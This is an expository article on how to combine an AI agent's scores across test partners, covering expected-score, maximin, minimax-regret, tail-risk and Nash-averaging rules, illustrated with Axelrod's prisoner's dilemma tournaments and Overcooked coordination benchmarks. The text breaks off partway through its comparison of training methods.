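# Worst-case, expected and regret criteria for scoring agents with unknown partners

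## Scores across partners and the rules that combine them

Many AI agents work among others. A driving system shares the road with human drivers, a surgical robot assists surgeons with different habits, and a purchasing program bargains with sellers and their software. How well such an agent does depends on whom it meets, and developers cannot test it with everyone it will meet. So they pair it with a sample of *partners*, which are any humans or artificial agents that the tested agent interacts with, whether friendly, indifferent or hostile. Each pairing gives a score, and someone must combine the scores into a single judgment about whether to release this agent, a rival version, or neither.

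Most of the rules for combining an agent's scores across partners predate such agents. Statisticians and economists worked out several of them between the 1930s and the 1950s for the more general problem of choosing among options whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Here, the unknown state is the partner. The decision theorists Luce and Raiffa made this connection when they described a game as a decision in which all the uncertainty comes from what the other players will do. The rules often rank agents differently, and this can happen with only three scores per agent.

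### Why a score needs a partner

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. How well a policy does depends on the agent's partners. For example, keeping left is safe when other drivers also keep left, but dangerous when they keep right.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples from Overcooked, a two-player video game about cooking and serving dishes. The agent should pick up the soup and deliver it if its partner has walked away from the keyboard, but should get out of the way if the partner is holding the soup and insists on delivering it. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner, and these two partners have different best responses.

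*Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) proves that in some problems an agent does arbitrarily worse than it would if it knew its partner's type. The theorem covers agents that follow one fixed policy and react only to the current situation. An agent with memory may infer its partner's type and recover some of the loss.

Once a tester fixes the partner, though, the problem becomes an ordinary one. Suppose the world is in state $s$ and the agent takes action $a$. The partner $\sigma$ takes action $b$ with probability $\sigma(b \mid h)$, where $h$ is what it has seen so far, and the world then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. Summing over everything the partner might do gives

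$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_b \sigma(b\mid h)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The partner's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. From the agent's position, the partner is another source of chance in its surroundings. Knott and colleagues write that the other agents become "part of the environment", and they are a hidden part because the agent cannot read their policies. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, apply the same idea to whole teams, treating each combination of teammates as a distinct environment. This is why experiments on unfamiliar mazes can be relevant to unfamiliar partners.

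A partner is "fixed" here if its policy does not change. It may still retaliate, forgive or learn during an encounter, as long as it follows the same rule in doing so. People do not stay fixed over the life of a product. Knott and colleagues point out that the true distribution of performance in use is never available before deployment, because deploying the agent changes the inputs it receives.

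### The rules and where they come from

The score $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is agent $\pi$'s average result over many encounters with partner $\sigma$, where higher is better or safer. The *partner set* $\Sigma$ contains the partners that the test covers, and a *partner distribution* $\beta$ gives each of them a probability.

The *expected score* is the average weighted by those probabilities:

$$U(\pi,\beta)=\sum_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\beta(\sigma)\,U(\pi,\sigma).$$

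Testers who don't know how common each partner is often give them all the same weight. The classic source is Laplace's *Essay on probabilities*, which reduces questions of chance to "cases equally possible", meaning cases we are equally undecided about. Sinn (1980) offers a modern argument for equal weights in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*. Someone who cannot tell which state is likelier should not mind if the prizes attached to the states are swapped. If we add a standard axiom about lotteries, that person must choose as if every state had the same known probability. Machine-learning researchers usually assume equal probabilities without arguing for them. For instance, *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains an agent to maximize its average return against a set of fixed policies, each equally probable at the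 start.

The *worst-case score* needs no probabilities:

$$U_{\min}(\pi)=\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}U(\pi,\sigma).$$

The *maximin rule* chooses the agent with the highest worst-case score. It comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, and is also called minimax because he wrote results as losses and minimised the maximum loss. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the rule to a 1939 paper. Wald later described the statistician as playing a game against Nature. He granted that Nature hardly wishes anyone harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. With partners, this assumption is sometimes true, since a fraudster does want the agent to lose.

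Leonid Hurwicz proposed rating each option by $\lambda$ times its best result plus $(1-\lambda)$ times its worst, where $\lambda$ is a "coefficient of optimism". TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) present this rule as a mixture of the optimist's and the pessimist's strategies.

Two other rules look at the bottom of the list without staking everything on the single lowest entry. The *percentile score* at level $\alpha$ is the score that the agent falls below with at most a share $\alpha$ of partners:

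$$q_\alpha(\pi)=\max\{\,s:\Pr_{\sigma\sim\beta}\big(U(\pi,\sigma)<s\big)\le\alpha\,\}.$$

The *tail average*, which finance calls conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean score over the worst share $\alpha$ of partners:

$$T_\alpha(\pi)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(\pi)\,du.$$

For a finite list, the tail average is the weighted average of the scores taken from the lowest up until their weights add up to $\alpha$, counting only part of the last one if necessary. At $\alpha=1$ it is the expected score, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it becomes the worst-case score. A percentile doesn't measure how bad the scores below it are. If the agent's score with its worst partner drops from poor to catastrophic, the tail average will fall, but the fifth percentile may not change. Both rules need a partner distribution, because "the worst five per cent" is undefined without one.

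*Regret* compares the agent with what was achievable. If $U^*(\sigma)$ is a benchmark score with partner $\sigma$, then

$$R(\pi,\sigma)=U^*(\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma),\qquad R_{\max}(\pi)=\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma}R(\pi,\sigma),$$

and the *minimax-regret rule* is to choose the agent whose largest regret is smallest. The rule is Leonard Savage's, from a 1951 review of Wald's work, although Sinn credits Jürg Niehans with it as well, in 1948. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revised edition of a book from 1954, calls the quantity "loss" and complains that "regret" is too charged with emotion.

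Savage wanted the change because he thought plain maximin untenable. In his example, a man suspects that his ladder is defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a payoff of −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Under maximin he throws it away, whatever evidence tests give that it is sound, because any plan that sometimes leads him to use the ladder does worse than −1 if the ladder is defective.

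Minimax regret can lead to a different choice from maximin. If the test is right nine times in ten, obeying it yields −1.9 on average when the ladder is defective and +0.8 when it is sound. Under maximin the man throws the ladder away, because that yields −1 in either case. The best achievable results are −1 with a defective ladder and +1 with a sound one, so obeying the test has regrets of 0.9 and 0.2, while throwing the ladder away has regrets of 0 and 2. Under minimax regret he obeys the test, because its largest regret is 0.9 rather than 2.

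If only the worst-case score counts, an agent that is cautious in its first few exchanges with a new partner, and then trusts that partner if it has behaved well, can rank below an agent that never trusts anyone.

Regret can sensibly be measured against either the highest score any policy could reach with that partner, known as the best response, or the score of the best candidate under test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which deals with game levels instead of partners, measures regret against the best policy in a restricted set, to allow for an agent that cannot observe everything about its level. A similar allowance makes sense for an agent that cannot tell in advance who its partner is. The best candidate's score is also far easier to compute, since finding a true best response means training a specialist for every partner. However, an agent's regret then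 depends on which other candidates are in the test, a feature that Sinn found unconvincing.

The worst-case score and regret both ignore probabilities. Villin and colleagues suggest using the worst-case score when results must be no worse than some limit, such as a limit on casualties in surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than one could have.

### One table, three winners

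Consider an example with three candidate agents and three partners. The ordinary partner is competent and well-meaning, the error-prone one means well but makes mistakes, and the exploitative one takes whatever it can get. We can think of agent A as trusting, agent B as guarded with everybody, and agent C as somewhere between them.

| Agent | Ordinary | Error-prone | Exploitative | Mean | Worst | Largest regret |
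|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 66.7 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 40 | 46.7 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 25 | 58.3 | 25 | 20 |

No agent beats another with every partner, so none can be ruled out immediately. A has the highest expected score when the partners are weighted equally. B has the highest worst-case score, 40, so maximin selects it. Regret is measured against the best score any agent achieves with each partner, which is 100 with the ordinary partner, 90 with the error-prone one and 40 with the exploiter. In that order, the regrets are 0, 0 and 30 for A, 50, 40 and 0 for B, and 20, 20 and 15 for C. Minimax regret selects C because its largest regret, 20, is the lowest of the three, although C is not the best agent with any of the partners.

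That verdict depends on the benchmark. Suppose an agent built for the exploiter could score more than 75 with it, and regret is measured against that best response. C's regret with the exploiter then rises above 50. B's largest regret stays at 50 until that agent's score passes 90, and even then it remains below C's. The choice therefore moves to B, although A, B and C have not changed.

With equal weights, the tail average never ranks C above both other agents. For any tail up to a third of the partners, it equals the score with the exploiter, so B leads. B keeps the lead until the tail covers seven-twelfths of the partners, where all three agents tie at about 44.3, and beyond that A leads. Under the percentile score, the lead switches from B to A when the level reaches one third. These two rules add little information with so few partners. Among equally weighted partners, a five per cent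 tail differs from the worst case only when there are more than twenty partners, and estimating such a tail well takes many more.

Equal weights put the exploiter's probability at one third, which may be far too high or too low. Let it be $p$, and let the other two partners share the remainder equally. The expected scores are then

$$A:\ 95-85p,\qquad B:\ 50-10p,\qquad C:\ 75-50p.$$

A has the highest expected score when $p$ is below $4/7$ (about 0.571), C when $p$ is between $4/7$ and 0.625, and B when $p$ is above 0.625. For a public product in which one partner in a hundred is an exploiter, A is best by a wide margin. B could be the right choice under the same rule for an agent that guards a payment system, where most of those who engage with it at length may be thieves.

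If a tester knows only that $p$ lies between, for example, 0.2 and 0.6, decision theorists call the distributions that remain possible an *ambiguity set*. All three expected scores fall as $p$ rises, so the worst distribution in this range is $p=0.6$, where A and B both average 44 and C averages 45.

C's band is narrow, which shows a drawback of minimax regret. If one partner in a thousand is an exploiter, choosing C over A loses about 20 points with nearly every partner to gain 15 with the rare exploiter. Savage illustrated the difficulty with an imagined even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person would toss a coin to choose a side, although any sensible person would bet against obsolescence.

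Savage gave the rule only a limited defence. He thought it appealing when the largest regret it permits is small compared with the regrets that other serious options risk, because its supporters can then answer any rival proposal by pointing out how little there is to lose. This defence is weak for the table's example, where the largest regret is 20 under the rule and 30 and 50 under the other options. By the 1972 edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had grown up with.

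Savage, like Wald, let the decision-maker randomise, as with the coin in that example. Here, randomising reduces the maximum regret. If a developer randomly assigns A to one encounter in seven and C to the other six, the average regret is 17.1 with each of the three partners, lower than C's maximum regret of 20. At the threshold $p=4/7$, where A and C have equal expected scores, each also has an expected regret of 17.1. No other partner distribution makes the smallest expected regret higher, so this is the *worst-case distribution* for regret. Randomising doesn't improve the worst-case score in this table, because every agent scores lowest with the exploiter, and B scores higher with it than the other agents do.

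Savage's second reading of the rule suits a release committee whose members agree on the scores but disagree about how common exploiters are. Suppose one member thinks $p=0.1$ and would give up 16.5 expected points by accepting C in place of A, while another thinks $p=0.9$ and would give up 11 by accepting C in place of B. Under A the second member would give up 22.5, and under B the first would give up 37.5, so C is the compromise that minimizes the largest loss to any member. Savage admitted that this was "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or ninety do.

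### The set, the weights and the rule

Every verdict above depends on three separate choices: which partners are in the set, how much weight each one gets, and how the scores are combined. These choices are easy to confuse. If a developer adds a dozen hostile partners to a test and reports the new average, only the set and its weights have changed. The scores are still averaged, so this isn't worst-case testing, though the developer may call it that. Similarly, a critic who objects that the average hides failures may be objecting to the weights rather than to averaging.

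If the exploiter is removed from the set of partners in the table, A wins by every rule, with a worst score of 90 and no regret. If the exploiter stays and near-copies of it are added, with all partners weighted equally, the agent with the highest average changes. A still leads with two exploiters among four partners, but C leads with three among five, where the exploiters' share is 0.6, and B leads with four among six. The choices by maximin and minimax regret do not change as copies are added, because a minimum or maximum does not depend on how many copies of a partner are in the set.

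Those two rules have a different weakness, which is that one new kind of partner, however rare, can determine the result. Knott and colleagues describe a partner in Overcooked that stands at the delivery point, so that no soup is served and every agent scores zero. Adding such a partner to the table lowers all three worst-case scores to zero, so maximin can no longer distinguish between the agents. Every agent's regret with that partner is zero, since none could have scored higher, so minimax regret still chooses C.

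The rules also differ in what they require of the scores. Maximin requires only that the scores rank results correctly. Averages and regrets use the differences between scores, so a drop from 100 to 80 must matter exactly as much as a drop from 40 to 20. If low scores represent injuries and high scores represent convenience, that assumption is false, and the tester has to rescale the scores before using averages or regrets. Every rule for combining scores is open to some objection of this sort, and *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) builds on these objections in an axiomatic study of the competing criteria.

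For an expected score, giving a partner zero weight is the same as leaving it out of the set. A tester who averages therefore doesn't need to worry much about which unlikely partners to include, but must choose their probabilities carefully. The worst score and the largest regret don't depend on probabilities, so a tester who uses either must take care over which partners belong in the set.

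## Tournament averages: Axelrod's entrants and copied agents

When a tester averages scores with equal weights, each kind of partner counts in proportion to its share of the partner set. The best-known example is a pair of computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980. Each program served as a partner for all the others, so the contestants together chose the partner set.

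The programs played the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. On each move, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more on any single move, whatever the other player does. But over 200 moves, two players who always cooperate earn 600 points each, while two who always defect earn 200 each. A player can also respond to a defection by defecting on later moves.

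### Two tournaments with different fields

For the first tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) recruited entrants mainly from experts in game theory. They submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that cooperated at random half the time. Each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself. *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) records that Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to reduce the effect of luck. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score. It cooperates on the first move and then repeats its partner's previous move.

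*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the second tournament. Axelrod gave all 62 entrants the analysis of the first tournament and again added the random program. Match lengths varied and were unknown to the players, so nobody could plan a defection on the last move. Tit for Tat won again, although every entrant knew it had won the first tournament. Axelrod concluded that a program does better if it is not the first to defect, retaliates when provoked, and is somewhat forgiving.

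The score behind this conclusion is an expected score with equal weight on every program submitted, and Axelrod's results show that the ranking depends heavily on which programs are entered. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Axelrod had sent it to prospective contestants as a sample program. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, and it came 24th. Some of the new programs tested whether their partners were slow to retaliate. One of them, Tester, defected on the first move and then, if its partner did not retaliate, on every other move from the fourth onwards. Tit for Two Tats never retaliated against Tester because Tester never defected twice in a row.

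A single partner can also determine how the top agents rank. In the first tournament, the programs that were never the first to defect scored about the same with each other, so their ranking depended on their scores with the other programs. Axelrod called one of these others, Downing, a "kingmaker". It estimated how its partner responded to cooperation and to defection, but its starting assumptions made it defect on the first two moves. The responses of Tit for Tat and the runner-up led Downing to cooperate, whereas the other cooperative programs did badly with it. If all the leading candidates for release do equally well with most partners, their ranking by average score over fifteen partners may depend on only one or two of those partners.

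### Changing the weights

Axelrod checked the result of his second tournament by changing how much different partners counted. He used a regression to find five programs such that an entrant's scores with them predicted its overall average very well. He treated each of the five as representing a larger group, and treated the variation they didn't explain as a sixth group. He then calculated six hypothetical tournaments, each giving one group five times its original influence. Tit for Tat came first in five of them and second in the other.

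Reweighting the entrants is a real test of the weights, and most benchmark averages are tested less, but it covers only partners like those already in the field. No reweighting, such as multiplying the influence of the strategy Tester by five, can show how Tit for Tat does with a kind of partner that nobody submitted.

Axelrod's *ecological simulation* let the weights change with the results. Each of the 63 programs began with an equal share of an imaginary population. If $x_i$ is the share of program $i$ and $U(i,j)$ its score with program $j$, its share in the next generation is

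$$x_i'=x_i\,\frac{U(i,x)}{\sum_k x_k\,U(k,x)},\qquad U(i,x)=\sum_j x_j\,U(i,j).$$

A program that scores above the population's average becomes more common, and the others then meet it more often. Low-ranking programs soon dwindled. Paul Harrington's entry, the only program in the top fifteen that defected first, grew for a while by exploiting weak partners, then declined as they disappeared. Tit for Tat kept its lead throughout.

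The simulation is a reasonable model of people seeing which strategies score well and copying them. It is a poor model of an agent's first weeks in use, when exploitable and incompetent partners are still present. It also removes partners that score badly, but a product may have to serve such partners well, since a confused customer doesn't leave the market because their own strategy scores badly.

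### Later criticism and reruns

In 2015, Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Andrew Colman re-analysed data from Axelrod's first tournament, together with newer data. They argued that the success of Tit for Tat depended on the design of the tournament, the criterion of success and the particular payoffs.

The scoring criterion matters because Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner within a match. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it never takes advantage of a partner more often than the partner has taken advantage of it. It wins tournaments by reaching high joint scores with many partners, and would do badly if the organiser counted matches won. A generous version of Tit for Tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, came second by average score and 18th by number of wins in a tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, according to *Overview of past Tournaments* in the documentation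 for Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies.

A program's rank in a single run also depends on luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code of the 63 programs and reran the second tournament 25,000 times with different random seeds. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won about 31 per cent. Their average scores differ by only 0.017 points per move. Borufsen's program behaves much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation, and it switches to defection if its partner seems random or mostly hostile. A program called Champion fell from second place in the original tournament to twelfth in the reruns. Knight and colleagues found a programming error in it that may have affected the original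 result.

The code for the first tournament is lost. The blog Un peu de math tried to recreate the tournament, and Tit for Tat finished eighth, but that result could be due to mistakes in rebuilding the other programs as easily as to chance.

Knight and colleagues then added one, two, three or four of 209 newer strategies from the library to the original entrants, in every possible combination, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit for Tat won 85 per cent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. When all 209 joined at once, the best of the 1980 programs was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Most of the programs above it came from automated training and seemed to do well partly by exploiting weaker strategies.

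So the 1980 result holds when a few new partners are added but fails when newcomers outnumber the original field. Knight and colleagues attribute the robustness to how cooperative that field was. Its programs cooperated on three-quarters of moves, because many contestants had read about Tit for Tat and designed something that resembled it or did well with it. There is no better reason to think the 272-strategy field represents real partners. It consists of strategies that researchers found interesting enough to program, and a trained strategy may do worse with partners unlike those in its training.

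Mistakes also change the ranking. If a mistake flips one cooperation into a defection, two copies of Tit for Tat will take turns defecting until another mistake occurs, and each will average 2.5 points per move instead of 3. When Knight and colleagues flipped one per cent of moves among the original 63 programs, Borufsen's fell to tenth place but still finished ahead of Tit for Tat.

### What maximin and regret would choose

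Maximin, applied to all conceivable partners in a 200-move match, would have ranked a program that always defects above Tit for Tat. Constant defection earns at least 1 point per move, or 200 in total. No program can guarantee more, because a partner that always defects limits any program to 1 point per move. Tit for Tat's lowest possible total is 199, because such a partner exploits it on the first move. The two guarantees differ by only one point, but with Tit for Tat as the partner, constant defection earns 204 points and cooperation earns 600.

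Regret is no more helpful if the partner set includes every conceivable partner. One such partner cooperates on the first move, then defects for ever if the agent opened by cooperating and cooperates for ever if the agent opened by defecting. With this partner, an agent that opens by cooperating can earn at most 202, while one that opens by defecting can earn 1,000. A partner with the opposite responses causes similar regret for an agent that opens by defecting. Every agent with a fixed opening move therefore has a maximum regret of nearly 800, so minimax regret does little to distinguish between them. Both rules need a narrower partner set to be useful in this game.

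### How copies distort an average

In the table of agents A, B and C, listing the exploiter three times gave C the highest average instead of A, and listing it four times gave it to B. Testers can easily include near-copies of a partner by accident. For example, a developer who makes twenty test partners by giving one language model twenty sets of instructions might get twenty partners with nearly the same habits. Axelrod's second field also had much redundancy. In the rerun by Knight and colleagues, an entrant's scores with the five representative programs explained about 96 per cent of the variation in overall averages, so scores with the other 58 partners added little information. The five programs had very different weights. A point gained with the program by Graaskamp and Katzen raised the predicted average more than three times as much as a point gained with Tester.

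Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings, have the same problem. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three agents, here called Rock, Scissors and Paper. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock, each nine times in ten, so all three have the same Elo rating. Adding a second copy of Paper moves Scissors to 63 and Rock to −63. Those ratings imply that Scissors will beat Rock about two times in three, although Rock still beats Scissors nine times in ten.

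### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to choose the weights so that copies make no difference. It begins with the probability $p_{ij}$ that agent $i$ beats agent $j$, which they convert to log-odds:

$$A_{ij}=\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}.$$

An even match gives 0, a 99 per cent chance of winning gives about 4.6, and a 1 per cent chance gives about −4.6. The table of results is *antisymmetric* ($A_{ij}=-A_{ji}$) because one agent's advantage is the other's disadvantage.

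The next step uses the table to define a game between two imaginary "meta-players". The first chooses a probability distribution $p$ over the agents, and the second chooses a distribution $q$. The first receives $p^{\mathsf T}Aq$, the average log-odds that an agent drawn from $p$ beats an agent drawn from $q$, and the second receives the negative of that, so the game is *zero-sum*. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither meta-player can do better by changing only its own distribution. Here an equilibrium distribution is a mixture of agents that no single agent beats on average.

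There may be many such mixtures. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and prove that it is unique. They call it $p^*$. Each agent's rating is its average result against partners weighted by this equilibrium mixture, $n=Ap^*$.

With a 99 per cent chance of winning each favourable match, the example looks like this:

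| Agent | vs Rock | vs Scissors | vs Paper | Equal-weight average | Equal-weight average with a second Paper | Nash average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Scissors | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Paper | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second Paper gives Scissors another opponent it beats and Rock another it loses to, so Scissors falsely looks superior under equal weights. Without the copy, the equilibrium weights are one third each. With the copy, any division of Paper's third between the two copies is an equilibrium, and the most even division gives each copy one sixth. Paper's total weight doesn't change, so the ratings stay at zero. Milnor also included insensitivity to duplicated columns among the formal conditions he used to compare decision rules.

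### Equilibrium weights and the partners met in use

These weights come from a contest in which each side chooses the strongest mixture of agents it can. They don't measure how often anyone will meet a given partner. For instance, if one agent has better than even odds against every other, it receives all the weight, and the ratings then show only how each agent does against that one.

Balduzzi and colleagues also give a version for agents and tasks, which fits a test with separate partners. One meta-player chooses agents to make the score high, and the other chooses tasks to make it low. If we apply this to the table of A, B and C, the second meta-player puts all the weight on the exploiter, because every agent scores lowest with it. The ratings are 10, 40 and 25 even if the exploiter is listed four times, so B wins, as under maximin.

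This verdict depends on the units, though. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to Atari video games, they first rescaled the scores on each game to run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The same rescaling changes the table:

| Agent | Ordinary | Error-prone | Exploitative | Equal-weight average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
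| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium now puts half the weight on the error-prone partner and half on the exploiter, and all three agents tie. The ordinary partner gets no weight in either version, although most users of a public product may be like that partner. In the rescaled table, A and B score the same with the error-prone partner as with the ordinary one, and C scores lower, so a meta-player trying to keep scores down never needs the ordinary partner.

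The method generally produces ties at the top, because agents that share the equilibrium weight must have equal ratings. In the Atari comparison of 20 agents on 54 games, the human baseline tied with the best programs under Nash averaging. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the set of games favoured what programs of the time did well. That is useful to someone designing a benchmark, but a tie is little help to a release committee choosing between the leading candidates.

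They acknowledge several limitations of the method. It can only find differences that the tested agents bring out, so a weak set of candidates produces misleading task weights. It takes control of the weights away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer others. The weights can also jump after a tiny change in the data. In one of their examples, slightly strengthening the leading agent moves the weights from an even split between two agents to the leader alone, and a third agent's rating drops from 0 to about −1.5.

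Counting only wins can also discard information that matters with partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defects never finishes a match behind its partner, and it beats any partner that ever cooperates with it. A Nash average based on matches won would therefore rank it at the top, even though it earns 204 points with Tit for Tat where a cooperator would earn 600. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) uses a zero-sum score of this kind for 30 strategies in the repeated dilemma. Such a score measures the ability to come out ahead, which is the wrong quantity for an agent meant to help the people it deals with.

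### Copies outside zero-sum games

Most dealings with partners are not zero-sum, since both sides can gain from cooperation or lose from a collision. In such games, choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy no longer protects against copies, as Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) show in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

Their example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If both go straight, each gets −12. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. Against a driver who does that, swerving and going straight both yield −1/12 on average, so the two actions have equal ratings.

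The third equilibrium, where both drivers usually swerve, has the highest entropy because the other two involve no randomness. If "straight" is listed twice for each driver, a driver who always goes straight can choose between the copies by a coin toss, which adds one bit of entropy to each of the other two equilibria. The third gains less because its drivers rarely go straight. Its entropy, summed over the drivers, rises from 0.83 bits to 0.994, just below the 1 bit of each of the others. The selection rule therefore stops choosing the third equilibrium and no longer makes a unique choice, since the other two tie. In each of those, the driver who swerves gets −1 from swerving and −12 from going straight, so the redundant copy has changed the ratings.

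Liu and colleagues' remedy is a different measure of evenness, *affinity entropy*, which takes account of how similar the actions are. They compare the payoffs of each pair of actions against everything the other players might do, and treat two actions as copies if the payoffs always match. In the simplest setting of their formula, and with exact copies only, the measure becomes

$$H=1-\sum_c m_c^2,$$

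where $m_c$ is the total probability of all the copies in group $c$. A coin toss between two copies of "straight" adds nothing to $H$, because the group's total is unchanged.

They use this measure to find a starting point that gives each distinct group of actions the same total probability. In Chicken this is one half for swerving and one half for going straight, however often the list repeats either action. From there they follow a path of equilibria for players who choose better actions more often but make random errors. They gradually reduce these errors towards zero. The path leads to the equilibrium in which both drivers usually swerve, whether or not the copy is included.

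Liu and colleagues also tried the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts. One meta-player, the "king", chose a model, a "rebel" chose a rival, and a third chose a prompt and scored points when the two models' answers differed in quality. They then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo ranking fell sharply once they had added 250, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings with as many as 500. When they added near-copies instead, the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, so the ranking itself is less trustworthy than the finding that it was stable.

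If prompts stand in for partners here, the weights go to partners that separate the leading candidates. These partners may not be the most hostile or the most common. Liu and colleagues found that a small subset of prompts heavily influenced the ratings. That subset is worth inspecting for a developer who wants to know what distinguishes two strong agents. Estimating how the agents will do with the public requires a separate set of weights.

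Removing the effect of copies can also remove useful evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that in voting theory, by contrast, repeated votes are supposed to count. If 250 people send the same request because they all need the same thing, the repetition is evidence about the partner distribution. An equal-weight average treats every repetition as such evidence, while ratings built to ignore copies treat none of it that way. Neither calculation can show why a partner appears so often in the data, so a tester who wants an expected score in use has to find that out separately.

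## Overcooked: choosing test partners that predict results with humans

A tester who doesn't know how common each kind of partner will be can still check whether agents rank in the same order when they play with a set of artificial partners as when they play with people. Researchers have made this comparison several times in Overcooked, the game from which Knott and colleagues took their examples. In the research version, two chefs share a small grid kitchen. They put onions into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and carry the soup to a serving point, and each soup earns the team 20 points. A partner may be clumsy or have odd habits, but it shares the agent's score, so results from the game are evidence about well-meaning partners and reveal very little about exploiters.

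Some kitchens require more coordination than others. Counter Circuit is a ring-shaped corridor around a long counter. Players can carry onions around the ring, where they may block each other, or pass them across the counter, which is faster but needs a partner who expects it. Coordination Ring is smaller, and players mainly have to keep out of each other's way.

An agent that learns by *self-play*, with copies of itself as partners, tends to pick up habits that only those copies share, such as always walking clockwise. Many newer methods therefore train the agent with a varied population of partners, but testers often make the test partners in the same way as the training partners. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared separately trained populations of self-play agents and found that they behaved much alike. An agent that does well with such test partners may therefore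 only be able to cope with the kind it trained with. The usual alternative is a *human proxy*, a program that learns to imitate recorded human games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that proxies cover the range of human behaviour.

### How ZSC-Eval builds its test

ZSC stands for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practice. The toolkit first generates partners with different preferences. Each partner learns to maximise

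$$r_w=r+\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j,$$

where $r$ is the game's own reward, $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ has just happened, and $w_j$ is that event's weight. A weight of −20 on delivering soup, for example, discourages a partner from making deliveries itself, while +10 on putting ingredients into the pot makes it keen to do that job. At most three events have weights other than zero. A second agent learns alongside each partner and receives only the ordinary reward, so it becomes an approximate best response to that partner.

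Keeping $r$ in the formula discourages sabotage. The toolkit also discards any partner that cannot deliver a soup when paired with its best response. This rule would exclude the partner that blocks the serving point in Knott and colleagues' example.

Wang and colleagues next select up to 30 partners from as many as 194 candidates. Partners that behave differently can have the same best response, so they look for variety in the best responses. For each partner $i$, they count how often each event occurs in the best response's play, which gives a vector $\theta_i$. They then search for the subset of partners whose matrix of products $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$ has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if two of the vectors are identical and tends to be larger when they point in different directions, so the search avoids choosing partners that test the same skill. Finally, they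 add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

This selection removes copies, whereas Nash averaging reweights them. The remaining partners count equally, and the selection does not measure how common each one is among real users.

The last step scores the agent. For each partner, the toolkit divides the agent's score by the best response's score, and then combines the ratios into a number called *best-response proximity*, or BR-Prox:

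$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi)=\operatorname{IQM}_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\,\frac{U(\pi,\sigma)}{U^*(\sigma)}.$$

IQM is the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the results. The division stops highly skilled partners from dominating the average just because everyone scores more with them. Using it, Wang and colleagues also noticed that the methods they tested fell further short of the best response with expert partners than with moderate ones.

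### Comparing the rankings

Wang and colleagues compared five training methods. Besides plain self-play, these were:

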